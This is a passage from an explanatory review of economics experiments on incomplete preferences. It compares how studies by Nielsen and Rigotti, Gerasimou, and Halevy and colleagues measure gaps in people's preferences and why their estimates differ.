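The limits test completeness together with convexity and a weak form of transitivity, so a violation doesn't prove that completeness is the axiom that failed. Halevy and colleagues support their interpretation by comparing the answers with Bewley's model, with the added assumption that agents randomise when they have a gap in their preferences. This model keeps full transitivity and independence. It predicts that a student who gives a range of 40 to 70 per cent for one shape gives 30 to 60 per cent for the other, so the four end points average 50 per cent. The average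 was between 49 and 51 per cent in about half of the rounds with a range. They caution that they didn't design the experiment to test any particular theory of incomplete preferences.

### Why the estimates differ

Across the experiments, most people could rank most of the simple options they faced, but at least a substantial minority had some gaps in their preferences. People also chose less consistently when they had to pick one option. In Nielsen and Rigotti's data, 4 per cent of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 per cent of the strict preferences people stated when they could give other answers.

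The estimates of how many people have gaps differ widely because each counts a different kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour counted as a gap | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Answers "don't know" at least once (Nielsen and Rigotti) | 39% |
| Answers "don't know" or reverses a strict preference at least once (Nielsen and Rigotti) | 98% |
| Best explained by incomplete preferences, forced choice (Gerasimou) | 12% |
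| Best explained by incomplete preferences, free choice (Gerasimou) | 33% |
| Breaks the limits for convex preferences at least once (Halevy and colleagues) | 73% |

A single answer is enough to count someone in the first, second and last rows, so those shares would tend to rise if the experiments asked more questions. Gerasimou's figures depend on the whole pattern of 50 decisions, and a person with one or two gaps in their preferences may still be best described by complete preferences. People must notice a gap to answer "don't know", but they can reverse a choice without noticing one.

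People also report less indecision when admitting it means giving up the choice. In earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10 per cent of people showed indecision when the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know". When people could mark the choices they were unsure about but still made the final decision themselves, 87 per cent marked at least one.

The experiments' results on where gaps come from also seem to conflict, because how much of people's indecision comes from beliefs depends on which choices the experimenter gives them. Nielsen and Rigotti find that beliefs matter little, while Halevy and colleagues find many gaps that can only come from beliefs. The bets on shapes were often hard to judge, and differences in taste could not affect the choice, whereas the gambles on verbs required people to weigh a safer payment against a riskier one.
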